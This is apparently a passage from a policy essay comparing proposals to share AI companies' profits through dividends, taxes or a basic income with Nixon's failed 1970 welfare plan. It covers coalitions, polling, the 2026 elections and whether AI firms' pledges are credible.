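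Nixon's plan had 65 percent approval in 1969 among those who knew of it, but it did not pass the Senate. In the table, only the job-training tax and the stock transfer without Sanders's name polled higher.

### How the two coalitions compare

The most obvious advantage today is that nearly everyone would receive something. The working poor had no organization to defend Nixon's plan, whereas an AI dividend would reach people who already vote, donate and write to Congress. But a large group will fight for a benefit only if it is large enough to matter to its members. Nixon's plan offered a family of four up to $1,600 in 1970, while a 5 percent stake in OpenAI and Anthropic would now pay about $17 a person.

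The few companies that would pay are also easier to unite against than millions of taxpayers. But AI companies have their own lobbyists, unlike the taxpayers who would have paid for Nixon's plan. A group called Leading the Future, whose backers include the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, started in 2025 with more than $100 million to spend on elections. Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York politician running for Congress, because of his work on AI safety rules. Bores later proposed an AI dividend as a kind of insurance for workers facing job loss, according to Collective Intelligence Project's *Built on Shared Knowledge*. Anthropic gave $20 million to a rival group that supports AI safety rules.

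The AI industry is divided over regulation. It might unite against a large tax, but so far its election spending has mostly been about who writes the safety rules. Sanders told reporters that the companies' ability to spend against their political opponents hinders his talks with executives.

Office workers who feel threatened by AI could be the coalition's most valuable new members, because they have more money and political influence than the families Nixon wanted to help. The Next Web reports that tech companies made nearly a third of US layoffs in the first half of 2026, and a Goldman Sachs economist estimates that about 15 million workers could lose their jobs over a decade.

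Most of that loss is still a forecast. Fortune (2026) reported in May that the Yale Budget Lab's measures of AI's effect on work were flat or following earlier trends. Unemployment was 4.3 percent in March and 4.0 percent in November, according to HRD America. Just Capital cites a Gallup finding that only 1 percent of laid-off workers gave AI as the main reason. In Verasight's June survey, 63 percent of adults said AI companies had made no difference to their finances. If people support sharing AI profits mainly because they fear losing their jobs, that support could fade, as the fear of automation did in the 1960s.

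The coalition's most serious weakness is disagreement over what to do with the money. Data for Progress asked about the same tax on AI companies with the revenue going to job training or to a basic income, and support was 15 points lower for the basic income. Santens replied that a basic income is the only option on the organization's list that would also help people who keep their jobs. He is right, but the coalition needs the voters in that 15-point gap, many of whom apparently want AI companies to pay but don't want the money distributed as a basic income.

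Ramzanali says that if lawmakers fail to tax AI, it won't be for lack of options. His list of 34 would help a legislator draft a bill, but having so many options makes it harder for supporters to unite behind one.

### What the November elections changed

Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins and will take control in January 2027. The law firm WilmerHale (2026) expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. Wyden, who has already proposed an AI tax, is the senior Democrat on the Senate Finance Committee and is in line to lead it. Russell Long, who led the committee in 1970, was skeptical of Nixon's plan.

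The election result was not a mandate for sharing AI profits. AI decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures, according to Transformer (2026), a publication about AI policy. The industry's campaign groups did badly, and groups favoring AI safety did well. Prices and the economy were the main issues. In *Universal Basic Income Could Worsen Inflation and Reduce Employment*, Corinth and Bandoch (2026) accordingly urged the new Congress to reject a basic income. They warned that an emerging alliance between Democrats and big technology companies could add trillions to yearly spending and bring back inflation.

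Their argument is strong against a basic income large enough to live on. Paying every American $1,000 a month would cost about $4.1 trillion a year. The argument is much weaker against a dividend funded by company profits or a tax. Such a dividend mostly moves spending power from one group to another, while a check funded by government borrowing adds to total spending.

Voters were clearer about data centers. Weidinger (2026), in *Will New Taxes on Data Centers Pay for Expanded Benefits?*, counted 47 ballot measures on them in 2026, most of which sought to restrict construction. Supporters of data centers won only once, in the small town of Harwood, North Dakota. Such opposition to data centers should make a tax on them easier to pass. But a town that keeps data centers out has none to tax, and people who want to stop construction may not care about sharing the profits.

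Until Trump's term ends in January 2029, any new tax or federal fund needs his signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override his veto, even if it passes through reconciliation. The elections also ruled out the $5,000 payment that Trump had offered every adult only if Republicans kept control of Congress. Without his agreement, Democrats can hold hearings and pass bills that he will veto, while states can set their own taxes and companies can make their own pledges.

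### Is outbidding under way?

The proposals are far apart. Altman has reportedly suggested that leading AI companies each donate 5 percent of their shares, while Sanders wants 50 percent. But Congress has not yet voted on any of these plans, so no member has had to reject a smaller one for giving too little. Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, has also proposed one of the modest plans, a tax that would start at 3 percent of AI sales. The essay on Schneier's blog recommends other policies over the Sanders stake but does not oppose it outright. The disagreement looks more like a competition between ideas than like the fight of 1970.

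That could change quickly, because from January a Republican president will face a Democratic Congress, as Nixon did. If Trump asked Congress to set up a fund for donated 5 percent stakes, many progressives would see $17 a person as an insult, and polls would give them a reason to demand more. Democrats would also be reluctant to hand him a popular achievement two years before a presidential election, as some were with Nixon.

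Rejecting a small fund would cost the public less than rejecting Nixon's plan did, because a 5 percent stake in OpenAI and Anthropic would pay only about $170 a person even if the companies became ten times as valuable. The best reason to accept the fund is that Congress could add to it later, but the companies could use their small gift as an argument against a larger tax.

Senators may offer unlimited amendments to a reconciliation bill, so a Republican opposed to any AI tax could also propose replacing Wyden's modest tax with the Sanders stake. Progressives would then have to vote publicly against their own idea or help add a provision that cannot become law.

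### Are the companies another Nixon?

MoveOn, a progressive campaign group, lists Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as people who "seem to agree" that the public should own some of the AI companies (MoveOn's *Tell Congress*). Both support this, but more conditionally than MoveOn implies.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei (2026) says that governments must prepare early because AI moves so much faster than they do. If AI permanently reduces the demand for workers, he thinks governments will probably need "long-term income support for a significant fraction of the labor force". He suggests that they could fund a basic income by taxing "relevant companies" or raising the tax on capital gains, and he also suggests investment accounts for everyone. The headline of Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic CEO Floats Tax on AI Firms to Fund Universal Income* (2026) leaves out the important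 condition that AI permanently reduces the demand for workers.

Anthropic's accompanying framework ties each policy to the unemployment rate, as The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* explains:

| Unemployment | Policies that Anthropic proposes |
|---|---|
| Around 5% | Investment accounts from birth, wage insurance, training subsidies |
| Around 10% | Larger unemployment benefits, help with basic needs |
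| Above historic highs | New taxes, with options such as a basic income or AI wealth funds |

Unemployment reached about 25 percent in 1933 and nearly 15 percent in April 2020. If it rose to 13 percent, it would be higher than in any postwar recession except the pandemic, but the framework's last stage would not yet apply. AI companies could also earn a huge windfall without causing mass unemployment. Anthropic partly covers this case by saying it would pay its "fair share" if AI companies make transformative profits, but it does not say how large that share would be.

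There is a reasonable case that the companies mean what they say. Anthropic's *A policy framework for AI's impact on work* (2026) states, "We are not seeking job displacement", and calls sharing the gains the central challenge. Amodei says he warns about lost jobs to give governments and businesses time to adapt. A company that only wanted to protect its profits would be unwise to tell voters that its product might take their jobs and that Congress might need to tax it. In 2016, long before OpenAI had large revenues, Altman announced he would help pay for a basic-income study, and the researchers published results that opponents of basic income now quote. Anthropic has also set aside 5 percent of its shares, which already costs its shareholders something.

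Many people are skeptical of the industry's motives. In Verasight's June survey, 43 percent thought AI companies' proposals for regulation were mainly meant to benefit the companies, and 9 percent thought they were mainly meant to protect the public. The question was about regulation, so it is only indirect evidence about profit sharing. The New Republic raises the more specific doubt that executives can offer a basic income as reassurance without paying for it, because only governments can provide one. Tamay Besiroglu, a founder of Mechanize, a startup that aims to automate all work, has predicted that a basic income could support people who lose their jobs.

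Anthropic's $200 million commitment, which Fortune reported in June with few details, is also small relative to its revenue. At its third-quarter pace, the company takes in that much in a little over a day.

Nixon went further than the AI companies have by sending Congress a bill with a guarantee level, a reduction rate and a cost. Amodei's phrase "relevant companies" commits nobody to a tax rate. In both cases, support required little sacrifice at first. Nixon got praise for his plan before he had to fight for it, and he retreated when conservatives told him it was losing votes. An AI company gains goodwill by supporting a tax that may be years away, and its interests will change when the tax becomes due.

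AI companies could do more damage by withdrawing their support than Nixon did. Once he lost interest, his plan lacked a sponsor, but he did not pay for a campaign against it. AI companies that changed their minds would have the money for one. Their support would be more credible if they backed a specific tax now, while unemployment is low and they still want the public's goodwill.
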